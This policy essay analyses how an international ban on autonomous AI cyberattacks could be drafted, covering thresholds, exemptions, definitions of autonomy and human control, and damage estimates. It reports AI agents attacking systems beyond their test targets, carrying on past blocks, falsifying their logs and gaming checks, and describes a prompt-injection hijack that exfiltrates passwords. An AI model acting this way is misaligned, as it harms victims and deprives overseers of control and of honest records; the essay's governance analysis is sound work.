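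Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, has suggested something closer to a capability threshold. The South China Morning Post reported that Geiss raised the idea of a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define, and wanted the United States and China to discuss it. A moratorium would take effect earlier than Sisson's rule. But to verify it, each government would need to know what the other's most advanced military systems can do, and neither is likely to reveal that. Sisson's rule is also hard to verify, because the victim of an attack can see the intrusion but not who or what started it.

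### Using estimates of risk to set a capability threshold

A drafter who chooses a capability threshold still has to decide how much capability is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting from a risk threshold, which directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, a risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage.

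Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle because the danger from a model also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access and how well society has prepared. A company that asks only whether a model could cause a disaster, and not how likely that is, may set its capability threshold too strictly. They consider the amount of computing used in training a much cruder indicator, suitable only for deciding which models to examine further. The EU's AI Act uses it in roughly this way, with a threshold of 10^25 operations.

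One recommended approach is to decide how much risk is acceptable, model the routes from a capability to the harm, and then set the capability threshold where the estimated risk exceeds the acceptable level. Developers then rely mainly on capability tests when they decide whether to release a model.

Suppose regulators decide that a model may add at most $100 million a year to losses from cyberattacks. They estimate that criminals would use it in 10,000 attacks a year that they would have attempted anyway, and that each success costs $1 million on average. The model reaches the limit when it raises the success rate by one percentage point, because that adds 100 successes. The regulators therefore set the capability threshold at the test score that corresponds to such a rise. But if criminals use the model in 100,000 attacks a year, a rise of only 0.1 percentage points reaches the limit, and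 the threshold is much too high.

This sensitivity is the main objection to the method, and Koessler and colleagues take it seriously. Past incidents provide little data, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. More than two years later, Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. They also noted that established methods for quantifying cyber risk assume human attackers rather than autonomous AI systems.

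Koessler and colleagues reply that unreliable estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of the release being blocked automatically. A regulator could have separate assessors estimate different steps of an attack to make it harder to produce a convenient number. They also argue that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model.

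I find this convincing for a company's internal decisions, but less so for a red line between states. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company might keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability is very beneficial or the estimates look unreliable. Since the estimates are nearly always unreliable, that excuse would be available most of the time. A binding agreement would do better to specify which test result counts as a breach, and to use risk estimates when the parties set or revise that result.

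### Exempting authorised security testing

Organisations hire testers to break into their systems and find flaws before criminals do. A ban on intrusions by AI agents would also stop testers from using agents for this work, unless the drafter exempts it. The exemption has to specify whose permission counts.

OpenAI (2026) first announced the Hugging Face intrusion as a "security incident during model evaluation". That was accurate, and OpenAI had authorised the evaluation, but it could not consent on Hugging Face's behalf. If a restriction exempted "security testing" or "safety evaluation" without requiring the consent of the target's owner, a developer could excuse a break-in by citing the test's purpose. The exemption would also cover the intrusions during Anthropic's exercises.

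An exemption that requires the owner's consent can still be abused. A tester with permission to attack "the company's systems" might enter a supplier's machines, or a shared server that holds other customers' data, and claim the contract covered them. A criminal could use a genuine contract with one firm as cover for attacks on others. The exemption would be harder to abuse if it required a written list of systems and dates, and ended when an agent went beyond the list. Honest testers will sometimes make mistakes, so the text could treat them more leniently if they stop at once and tell the owner. The case of Anthropic's research model, which stopped after recognising a real machine, would then be treated more leniently than that of the OpenAI agents that carried on, provided Anthropic had also noticed and told the owner promptly.

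A developer could also abuse the testing exception in a capability clause by keeping a model formally "under test" for months while its staff used it for everyday work. A time limit would help, as would outside checks that the test network is sealed. A developer's own assurance is not enough, because OpenAI mistakenly believed it had isolated its agents.

### Exempting states' own offensive operations

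Governments hack each other routinely and are unlikely to agree to stop. Interface says that states grudgingly accept espionage for national security, and notes that American and British officials have publicly said they will conduct more offensive cyber operations. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that customary international law does not prohibit espionage as such. The countries with the most capable hackers would probably reject a red line that covered all state cyber operations.

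But a general exemption for state operations would remove some of the most serious cases from the rule. Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and the FBI blamed North Korea for the $6.3 billion Binance theft of October 2026. A rule on autonomous attacks would not cover the Binance theft, because people made the main decisions, but a future theft of that size might not need people to make them. Governments can also use criminals as proxies. Interface's definition of a state-backed operation ranges from those a state merely encourages to those it has integrated into its own forces. If an exemption were that broad, a gang with a friendly government could claim it. One safeguard would be to exempt only operations that a government publicly acknowledges, since few governments want to acknowledge them.

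An exemption for espionage alone would be narrower, but an intruder who can read a power company's files may also be able to shut down its equipment later. A government that had broken in to prepare for sabotage could say it was only spying. Interface cites Volt Typhoon, a campaign against American critical infrastructure, as more aggressive than political espionage but short of armed conflict.

Exempting states may also become more dangerous. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), cyber weapons have rarely had broad, lasting effects, partly because attackers struggled to predict the results and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. AI agents reduce the need for experts, so an exemption that governments agreed to with today's operations in mind could later cover far more destructive ones.

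Sisson's proposal gives states no general exemption, but it limits only who may start an attack, and only against the most dangerous targets. CISS, the Tsinghua institute that runs the dialogue with Brookings, sees misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation between the United States and China. An agreement limited to non-state actors may be easier to reach, but it would leave out the military operations that Sisson and Jiang want to restrict.

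## Deciding whether an attack was autonomous

The Beijing line covers only attacks that an AI system carries out "autonomously", so whoever applies it has to find out what people decided and what they left to the agent. An attack involves several decisions, and people can keep some while giving up others. It helps to ask about five of them separately:

1. Goal: who decided that attacking a system was part of the job?
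2. Target: who picked this particular victim?
3. Method: who worked out how to get in and what to do once inside?
4. Go-ahead: who approved the attack on this victim before it began?
5. Stopping: who could have ended the attack, and chose to end it or carry on?

A person made a decision only if they knew what they were deciding, had time to think and could have chosen differently. This applies whether the person was the agent's operator or an outsider who had hijacked it. Failing to act can be a decision only if the person knew about the attack. For example, OpenAI's staff let testing continue after the alert of 27 June, but they did not decide to continue the attack on Hugging Face, because no agent got into its servers until about two weeks later.

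### Why the share of steps is a poor measure

A simpler approach would be to measure the agent's share of the work, which Anthropic put at 80 to 90% for the 2025 espionage campaign. But papers still differ on what to call that campaign. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues) calls it the first documented autonomous cyberattack. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, calls it "AI-assisted" in the introduction and an "autonomous hacking campaign" a few pages later. Whatever Claude's share of the work, people chose the targets and gave the go-ahead.

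The percentage also depends on what counts as a step. If a person takes 20 steps and an agent takes 80, the agent's share is 80%. If the agent then splits each of its steps into ten smaller requests, its share rises to about 98%, even though the person and the agent each make the same decisions as before.

The measure can also fail in the other direction. Someone with no technical skill might type every command a model suggests without understanding any of them. The person would then perform every step, even though the model chose the method and perhaps the target.

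*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI agents could undermine civilian control, mostly describes autonomy along five dimensions instead of giving it a single score: how long a task lasts, how many kinds of action the agent can take, how open its environment is, how much authority people have delegated to it, and whether it can create further agents. Only delegated authority bears directly on who made the decisions. The share of steps the AI carried out is still useful for forecasting, because it indicates how much skilled labour an attack requires.

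### Definitions in the literature

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise definition of an autonomous cyber weapon. Such a weapon operates within an authorisation set by a state, but it selects its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions against them, and no person approves the individual engagement in real time. The state may therefore set the goal and the outer limits, as long as the system decides the final target, the method and whether to proceed. This definition usefully distinguishes a general order from approval of a specific attack. For example, a commander who releases an agent against "enemy logistics firms" has not approved an attack on any particular firm.

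The restriction to states is harder to defend as a test of autonomy. Nayak and colleagues call the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, "plausibly autonomous", but exclude it because criminals carried it out. That suits a paper about state responsibility, but who deployed a system and who made its decisions are separate questions. None of the cases from 2025 and 2026 described earlier would qualify, because OpenAI and Anthropic are companies, and people approved the attacks in the espionage campaign and the Binance theft.

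The definition also covers software with no AI in it. One of the paper's examples is NotPetya, a self-spreading program released in 2017 that did an estimated $10 billion in damage. Its makers fixed its method in advance and gave it no built-in way to abort. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) distinguishes automation, which handles narrower or more constrained tasks, from autonomous systems, which can pursue goals in complex and unpredictable surroundings, which suggests that NotPetya was automated. It was not an autonomous AI cyberattack, but it shows that people can lose the ability to stop an attack even when no AI is involved.

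Nayak and colleagues are less convincing on Volt Typhoon, the campaign against American infrastructure. They treat it as autonomous partly because no operator reviews a set of targets continuously for five years. A long stay in a network suggests that nobody was watching all the time, but it doesn't show that software chose the targets.

Csernatoni and Pawlak draw the line elsewhere. They write that in the older, AI-assisted operations a person "still set the objective and drove the operation forward", while agentic systems choose their actions, evaluate the results and adjust, with limited supervision. This distinction works well for extreme cases, but in the 2025 campaign people set the objective and Claude chose most of its actions. The campaign therefore fits both descriptions, which may be why the paper uses both labels.

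Academic scales are finer, but the same number can mean different things on different scales. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts a standard for self-driving cars into six levels, from 0 to 5, according to who plans, scans, exploits flaws and repairs them. The system it describes as aiming for Level 4 still has a human supervisor. *CAI Fluency* (2025) uses the same scale and calls Level 5, full autonomy, theoretical. In *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), which draws on the same driving standard, Level 4 is already "fully autonomous". A treaty that banned "Level 4 attacks" would therefore have to specify which scale it used. Even an agent that did all the planning, scanning and exploiting could be attacking a target that a person had picked and approved.

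*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has the scale closest to the five questions. It ranks agents by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, because a very able model can work under close supervision and a weak one can run unsupervised. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, finds that the majority of autonomy evaluations rely on capability benchmarks, which measure what an agent can do rather than what its operator lets it decide. A rule on attacks would need to change how the scale of Feng and colleagues defines the user, who can be another AI, so an agent could have an "approver" without any person approving anything.

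### Told to attack, attacking as a means, or hijacked

People use "autonomous" for three situations that call for different remedies.

An agent may attack on an operator's orders. In the 2025 campaign, the operators sought and achieved intrusions, although they presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing. An ordered attack may still be autonomous if the operator names only a broad goal, such as stealing from any bank, and leaves the rest to the agent.

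An agent may also attack in pursuit of a harmless goal, as the agent researching Australian medicine spending did when it bypassed the Medicare portal's blocks. Csernatoni and Pawlak attribute this tendency to reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for success and can leave it indifferent to how it succeeds. They cite work by a US government centre showing that agents with flexible tools can exploit loopholes and game the checks around them. The Hugging Face agents fall between these two cases because they had orders to hack, but only test targets.

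In the remaining situation, an outsider has taken over someone else's agent. Csernatoni and Pawlak give the example of a company's agent that gathers information on threats from emails and the web. Using a technique called prompt injection, an attacker hides text in a web page that instructs the agent to collect passwords and send them to an outside server. The agent may comply because it cannot reliably distinguish text it should only read from instructions it should follow. The danger is greatest when an agent can read private data, take in material from the internet and send messages out.

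When an agent is hijacked, a person chose the goal, and probably the target and method too, even though to the company the agent looks like one that has gone rogue. If the five questions were applied only to the agent's operator, the answer each time would be "not the operator", and the attack would wrongly count as autonomous. An assessor therefore has to examine everything the agent read, as well as its operator's instructions. The remedies also differ, because stopping hijackers mainly requires better security, while an agent that attacks as a means to an end needs different training or tighter limits.

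### Two meanings of "meaningful human control"

Many proposals avoid the word "autonomous" and require meaningful human control instead. California's law on large AI developers uses a similar phrase, "no meaningful human oversight".

Jiang wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, and glossaries from a dialogue in which Jiang took part show why. American and Chinese experts wrote them in parallel so that each side would know what the other meant. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) defines meaningful human control as human confirmation at critical points of a mission, such as when verifying the target and before executing a strike. The Brookings definition requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to ensure that their actions are lawful, and have proper training. It also requires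 the weapon to have been designed and tested for effective control. Neither definition is official policy.

The Chinese experts focus on when a person must act, while the American experts focus on how much that person must understand. Suppose each country sends an agent against 50 companies. In one country, an officer confirms each target after seeing little more than a name. In the other, a well-informed commander decides once to release the agent, which then picks the 50 companies itself. Both countries could claim to have kept meaningful human control, the first under the Chinese wording and the second under one reading of the American wording.

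China's official position on autonomous weapons, which the Tsinghua glossary quotes, would rule out very few cyber agents. An "unacceptable" weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, no person intervenes during the entire mission, nobody can terminate it, it kills indiscriminately, and it evolves beyond what people predicted. An agent that steals money falls outside this definition because it isn't lethal, as does any agent with an off switch. But China also says that acceptable weapons must stay under human control and let people intervene at any time.

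Vague wording can suit governments. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, identify the strategic use of ambiguity as one of three principles in China's domestic debate. American writers also stretch the meaning of "human control". *Synthesized Command & Control*, an article from the US National Defense University, proposes building a commander's intent and limits into the AI system instead of relying on occasional human intervention. It presents this as preserving human authority, although a person might make no decision during the attack. After the September 2026 summit, China's official account stated that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and incident channel agreed on by the United States and China have no enforcement or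 verification mechanism.

### An operator who approves hundreds of actions a minute

Suppose an agent asks permission before every action, and its operator approves 300 requests a minute. That leaves a fifth of a second for each. If an informed decision takes 30 seconds, the operator can make only two a minute, and the agent decides the other 298 requests.

Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where 17,000 people controlled about 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 each. If each agent requested one approval a minute, an owner with that many agents would have less than a second to answer each request.

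This operator's role could meet the Chinese glossary's requirement, since a person confirms every critical point, but not the American one, because the operator makes no informed, conscious decision. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the operator is formally an approver but in practice little more than an observer.

Under the definition of Nayak and colleagues, the system would not be an autonomous weapon, because a person authorises each action. This is a serious gap, because the paper has a good method for judging human control but applies it only to systems that meet the definition. The method scores five things from 0 to 1: how well the deploying state understands the system, whether it can predict the system's actions, whether it can override them, how much time it has to intervene, and whether anyone can audit the record afterwards. The operator's rapid clicking would keep the system from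 being scored.

The paper acknowledges another weakness in its scoring, which is that high scores elsewhere, such as for good records, can make up for a low score on the power to override. It combines the five scores into a weighted average, with 30% of the weight on override, and compares the result with a pass mark that rises as the target becomes more likely to be civilian. For a target that is 85% likely to be civilian, the pass mark is 0.875. A system with 0.60 for override and perfect scores elsewhere gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.88, and passes. Nayak and colleagues therefore also require each score to pass a separate check. They describe the weights and scores as illustrative, so the exact pass mark matters less than this requirement.

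Requiring a person to approve every action is also the wrong standard for some defensive systems, which are useful because they respond faster than people can. Requiring 30 seconds of thought before each blocked connection would make the defence useless. However, AsiaOne describes a scenario from Jiang in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. A better rule would let people set limits in advance for actions inside their own network, and require a separate, informed decision before the system acts on anyone else's.

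The speed of approval doesn't by itself settle whether an attack was autonomous. An operator who spends an hour reading a plan of 300 actions against one named company and then approves it with a single click has made a real decision. The operators in the 2025 campaign intervened only a few times, but they did so at points where saying no would have changed the outcome.

### Scoring the recorded cases

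A loose definition, similar to Csernatoni and Pawlak's description of agentic systems, requires only that the agent chose its method, while a strict one requires that it made all five decisions. The table applies both definitions to the public accounts of each case.

| Case | Goal | Target | Method | Go-ahead | Stopping | Loose | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | People | People | Mostly Claude | People | People, at approval points | Yes | No |
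| Hugging Face | OpenAI for the test; agents for the real attack | Agents | Agents | Agents | Agents carried on until outside events cut them off | Yes | Arguably |
| Australian Medicare portal | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent carried on past blocks | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic test: company database | Anthropic | Claude, by mistake | Claude | Claude | Claude carried on | Yes | No |
| Anthropic test: malicious package | Anthropic | No one at first; then Claude | Claude | Claude | Claude carried on | Yes | No |
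| Anthropic test: mass scan | Anthropic | Claude | Claude | Claude | Claude stopped | Yes | No |
| Binance | People | People | People | People | People | No | No |

The Hugging Face attack is hard to score for autonomy because the answer depends on how one describes the goal. OpenAI had instructed the agents to hack something, but no human chose the target or approved the attack. Yang (2026), in *Who's watching the machines?*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, wrote that the attack happened "with no human direction", which is right only about the target and the approval.

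The only case that clearly meets the strict definition, a research agent that got into a statistics portal, is also one of the mildest. A gang could avoid the strict definition just by telling its agent to rob banks, because the gang would then have set the goal. The loose definition is too broad. It covers every case except Binance, and as agents improve it will cover most serious hacking, so the word "autonomously" will hardly narrow the Beijing line.

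A more useful rule is to count an attack as autonomous if no person knowingly approved attacking the actual victim. That would include Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and all three Anthropic tests, and exclude the espionage campaign and Binance. Approval should cover only the named target, so an agent cleared to attack one bank would be acting autonomously if it attacked another. Approval should also lapse once the operator can no longer stop the agent. The main drawback is that the rule would exclude state espionage like the 2025 campaign, however much of the work AI does, so governments would need other rules for it.

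### Records, and the incentive to add a token approval

Each decision leaves different evidence. The prompts, or instructions people gave the agent, show the goal and sometimes the target. Timestamped logs of the agent's actions show when the target first appeared and whether a person or the agent introduced it. The agent's written reasoning helps explain the method. To assess the go-ahead, investigators need records of who approved it, what was on their screen, how long they took and what they refused. Alerts and shutdown commands show who could have stopped the attack. To detect a hijacking, investigators also need the emails, files and web pages the agent read.

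Operators must keep these records where the agent cannot change them, since some of the Hugging Face agents falsified theirs. Csernatoni and Pawlak mention proposals for auditable action logs and for cryptographic identities that would show whether a person or an agent took an action. Neither helps much if a criminal operator deletes everything.

If human approval exempts an attack, operators have an incentive to add someone who approves every request without reviewing it. Some attackers will instead blame the agent, hoping to avoid a finding of criminal intent. An assessor therefore should not simply accept the operator's account of whether the attack was autonomous.

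Nayak and colleagues give the lower score when public reporting doesn't cover an aspect of control. A regulator could similarly presume that nobody approved an attack unless the operator produces a record of an informed decision. It could also check how often the operator refused the agent's requests. An operator who approved 10,000 requests and refused none probably wasn't reading them, though the agent may never have made a request that should have been refused.

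A regulator could test this directly at companies it supervises by slipping in a few requests that any attentive person would refuse, such as one to enter a hospital's network during a test of a retailer. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, another article from the National Defense University, argues that if identifiable mechanisms cause people to lose meaningful engagement, deliberate design can reduce that loss. For instance, operators could limit how many requests an agent may send per hour and make it wait for an answer. An attacker who uses agents for their speed would have little reason to accept the delay.

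## Setting and measuring the financial threshold

In September 2025 a cyberattack stopped the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover from building cars for about five weeks. The company reported £196 million (about $260 million) in exceptional costs from the incident for that quarter. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades major attacks, estimated the cost to the country at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion). Its figure is higher because it also counted lost production and losses to suppliers and dealers. If "serious financial losses" means more than $1 billion, this attack qualifies by the Centre's count but not by the company's.

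### What to count, for whom and for how long

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) sorts the costs of cybercrime into four types. Direct costs are money that criminals obtain through theft, fraud or ransom. Response costs include investigators, new equipment and legal fees. Defence costs are spending on prevention. Indirect costs include lost business, damaged reputations and stolen trade secrets. They also include deaths and lost public services, which need a separate scale.

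Suppose an agent locks a manufacturer's computers. The firm pays a $5 million ransom, spends $25 million on repairs and loses $60 million in profit while closed. Its suppliers lose another $40 million. The total is $5 million if only direct costs count, $30 million with response costs, $90 million with the firm's lost business and $130 million with its suppliers' losses. With a $100 million threshold, the attack is serious only if the suppliers' losses count.

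There is a good case for counting the losses of suppliers and customers, who had no say in the victim's security. But lost sales are a poor measure of those losses, because a supplier that sells nothing for a month also buys fewer materials, and some of its customers will order later or go to a competitor. Lost profit, plus costs such as rent and wages that continue during a shutdown, is a closer measure.

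Spending on cyber defence is easier to exclude, because most of it would happen with or without a particular attack. Stolen trade secrets are harder to deal with, because victims of espionage often cannot establish what the intruders took, let alone its value. A rule that requires a reliable figure therefore has to leave out most of these losses. Espionage campaigns like the one in 2025 would then rarely reach any financial threshold, however much they harmed the victims.

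The rule also needs a time limit, such as counting only losses within 12 months of discovery. Without one, the total can keep growing for years as lawsuits continue. Insurance payments should not reduce the total, since they only move the loss from the victim to the insurer.

The choice of estimator can matter more than any of this. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews past damage estimates for worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One published source puts the damage from the Melissa worm at more than $1 billion, but its creator's plea agreement put it at more than $80 million. Even for the English health service alone, two studies estimated the damage from the 2017 WannaCry worm at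 £5.9 million and £92 million.

Security firms can gain publicity from large damage estimates, and a victim that is suing also wants a large figure, while a developer facing a ban wants a small one. A workable rule would therefore name an independent estimator, require a published method and range, and specify which part of the range must exceed the threshold. Using the low end would protect developers from a ban based on a guess, but some serious attacks would then not trigger a ban.

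### The figures in law and company policy

California's definition of catastrophic risk counts only damaged or lost property toward its $1 billion threshold, and the whole sum has to come from one incident, according to the text of the law in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition after its amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), one kind of incident that counts is a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which is close to the Beijing line.

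The laws require large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but neither definition works as a ban. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that California penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, rather than for breaching a limit that applies to all companies.

The word "property" may also exclude much of the harm. New York's definition covers tangible and intangible property, so stolen cryptocurrency should count, but it is less clear whether a factory's lost production would. If a court excluded lost production, the Jaguar Land Rover attack, which cost an estimated $2.5 billion, might fall well short of the $1 billion threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 referred to damage to "rights in money or property", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. That wording might have given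 victims a better argument for including lost income.

Companies' own definitions vary far more. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined severe harm as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or grave injury to thousands of people. Lukosiute and colleagues report that Anthropic once referred to a similar sum but no longer gives an explicit figure, and that at least one AI company uses $1 billion. Outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind argument that one of its models could not cause "severe harm" and found no definition of the term. They had to adopt their own, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026).

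No known cyberattack has come near a threshold in the hundreds of billions of dollars. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that even $100 billion in damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. A company could use such a figure to decide which disasters to plan for, but if it defined "serious" harm, the Beijing line would prohibit almost nothing.

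*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, classed losses of $1 million to $100 million as "substantial", $100 million to $10 billion as "severe", and only those above $100 billion as "catastrophic". On this scale, an attack could be severe at $100 million in losses, a tenth of what California's definition of catastrophe requires.

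### Why reporting needs a lower figure than prohibition

European cybersecurity rules use much smaller sums because they are meant to determine when companies must report incidents. Under rules the EU adopted in 2024 for cloud companies, data centres and similar digital businesses, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. The company must then send an early warning within 24 hours. For banks and other financial firms, costs and losses above €100,000 are one criterion for a "major" incident, but exceeding that figure is not enough on its own.

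A mistaken report wastes some staff time but does less harm than a mistaken ban, which could take a useful model away from millions of people. Companies also have to report attacks before anyone knows the final loss. If they waited until losses passed $1 billion, authorities would hear about the worst attacks too late to help contain them, and would never hear about smaller attacks that might have served as warnings.

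The EU's phrase "could cause" also covers near misses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had administrator-level access but did limited damage, so a regulator interested in prevention would want a report even if the financial loss was small.

New York's law is weaker here. Developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the clause on financial harm refers back to catastrophic risk, and so to the $1 billion figure. An autonomous attack that cost $900 million and injured nobody would apparently not be reportable under that clause, though it could still be reportable if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

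A low figure would be just as unsuitable for a ban. A capable model with many users will probably contribute to a €500,000 loss somewhere, as email and ordinary hacking tools already do. A ban at that level would cover nearly every useful model, or, more likely, nobody would enforce it.

### What past attacks cost

No AI agent ran any of the attacks in this part on its own, but they help show what different thresholds would cover.

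NotPetya has the best-documented damage estimate of the large worm attacks, though it is still rough. Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study with a published method, by Crosignani and colleagues in 2023. Crosignani and colleagues added up the reported losses of eight companies outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared the eight companies' customers with similar companies that did not buy from them, and found that the attack had cut the customers' revenue by a further $7.3 billion. The total was $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, about four-fifths of it from companies that the worm may never have infected.

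This figure could be too high, since competitors may have picked up some of the lost sales. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, and Ukraine had about 75% of the infections. Halstead and Righetti put the total at roughly $17 billion after adjusting for the missing victims. They got only $2.6 billion when they started instead from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of the country's GDP. They trust this estimate less, partly because the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" at the time. Overall, they judge that the damage was on the order of $10 billion.

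WannaCry's estimated cost is $1 billion to $4 billion. The upper figure is based on each of about 230,000 infections costing as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000. That is probably too high, because NotPetya did more damage to the machines it reached.

The Jaguar Land Rover estimate comes from a model of lost output. In October 2025 the Cyber Monitoring Centre calculated the company's loss for each week without production, then added the effects on suppliers, dealers and local businesses. It estimated a total of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, assuming production would return to normal in January 2026. More than half of the loss fell on the company, and the attack affected over 5,000 British organisations.

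The Centre grades events from one to five, as meteorologists grade hurricanes, based on the total cost to the United Kingdom and the number of organisations or people affected. It considers only events that probably cost more than £100 million and hit several organisations. It put the Jaguar Land Rover attack in category 3. It put the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op earlier in 2025 in category 2, with an estimated cost of £270 million to £440 million.

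For an international rule, this system's main strengths are its independent estimator and published range. But it counts only British losses, so it would give a low grade to an attack that did severe damage in another country and little in Britain. And because it grades attacks by the number of victims as well as the cost, a multibillion-dollar theft from a single company could get a lower grade than a less costly attack on thousands of victims.

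The Binance figure of $6.3 billion is the value of what the thieves took. Calculating it requires no model of lost production, but it leaves out the cost of the response and any losses to other businesses. It also depends on the valuation date. If the stolen cryptocurrency later fell 40% in price, it would be worth about $3.8 billion, though Binance would still have lost $6.3 billion on the day of the theft. Using the value at the time of the theft is fairer, and it prevents later price changes from affecting whether an attack falls in the prohibited category.

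| Event | Estimated loss | Over $100 million? | Over $1 billion? | Over $10 billion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NotPetya, 2017, worldwide | About $10 billion; estimates run from $2.6 billion to $17 billion | Yes | Yes | Depends on the estimate |
| NotPetya, Ukraine only | About $560 million, from the finance minister's claim | Yes | No | No |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $1 billion to $4 billion | Yes | Probably | No |
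| Marks & Spencer and Co-op, 2025 | About $360 million to $590 million | Yes | No | No |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About $2.5 billion; range $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Binance, 2026 | About $6.3 billion | Yes | Yes | No |

A $10 billion threshold would cover NotPetya at most, and whether it did could depend on inflation alone. The academic study's figure of $9.1 billion is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars, so a rule has to specify which year's prices it uses. A $100 million threshold would cover everything in the table, including attacks on shops that most people would hesitate to say warrant international restriction.

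$1 billion looks like the best of the three thresholds for a prohibition based on single events. It separates the largest attacks from other expensive ones, and two American states already use it. Its main weakness is that it doesn't account for the number of attacks.

### Global cybercrime: $500 billion or $16.6 billion?

Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. The first figure is about 30 times the second, mainly because it estimates the worldwide cost, while the FBI's figure includes only losses reported to it.

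The FBI figure is the sum of losses that victims reported in complaints. They filed nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024, of which about 256,000 involved a loss of money. Most victims never complain. In 2016 the head of the complaint centre thought it heard from only 10 to 12% of American victims. About 85% of complainants in 2024 gave an American address, so the total is a poor measure of losses elsewhere. It also leaves out most spending on repairs and all spending on prevention. It may be too high in one respect, because victims report their initial losses and some later get money back.

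A simple correction is to multiply $16.6 billion by ten to account for unreported crime and by 3.8 to scale from the American economy to the world's, which gives about $630 billion. If victims report 90% of cases rather than 10%, the result is only $70 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from surveys, which also reach people who never complained. Their total has three parts:

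- Businesses and public bodies lose about $200 billion. In a British survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% had experienced a breach or attack, 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome, and the worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. That comes to about $726 per business. The researchers triple it to allow for other incidents, then scale it up to the whole British economy and the world.
- Individuals lose about $200 billion. This comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, whose losses to six kinds of crime averaged $49 a person.
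- Prevention costs about $100 billion, which is half of estimated global spending on cybersecurity. The researchers assume that the other half goes on responding to incidents.

The estimate of losses to individuals uses an outdated figure. The six crimes in the survey made up 30% of complaints about crimes against individuals in 2019 but only 14% in 2024. The listed inputs include the 14% share, but the printed calculation divides by 30%. With 14%, individual losses would be about $440 billion and the overall total about $740 billion. The estimate's range is wide enough to include that total.

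The business estimate can easily miss rare, very large losses, because fewer than 80 large businesses answered the survey's questions on cost. The method implies that British businesses lose about $3 billion a year, before the estimate is scaled up to include the public sector and the rest of the world. The Jaguar Land Rover attack alone cost about $2.5 billion, although that figure includes some types of losses that the survey may not capture.

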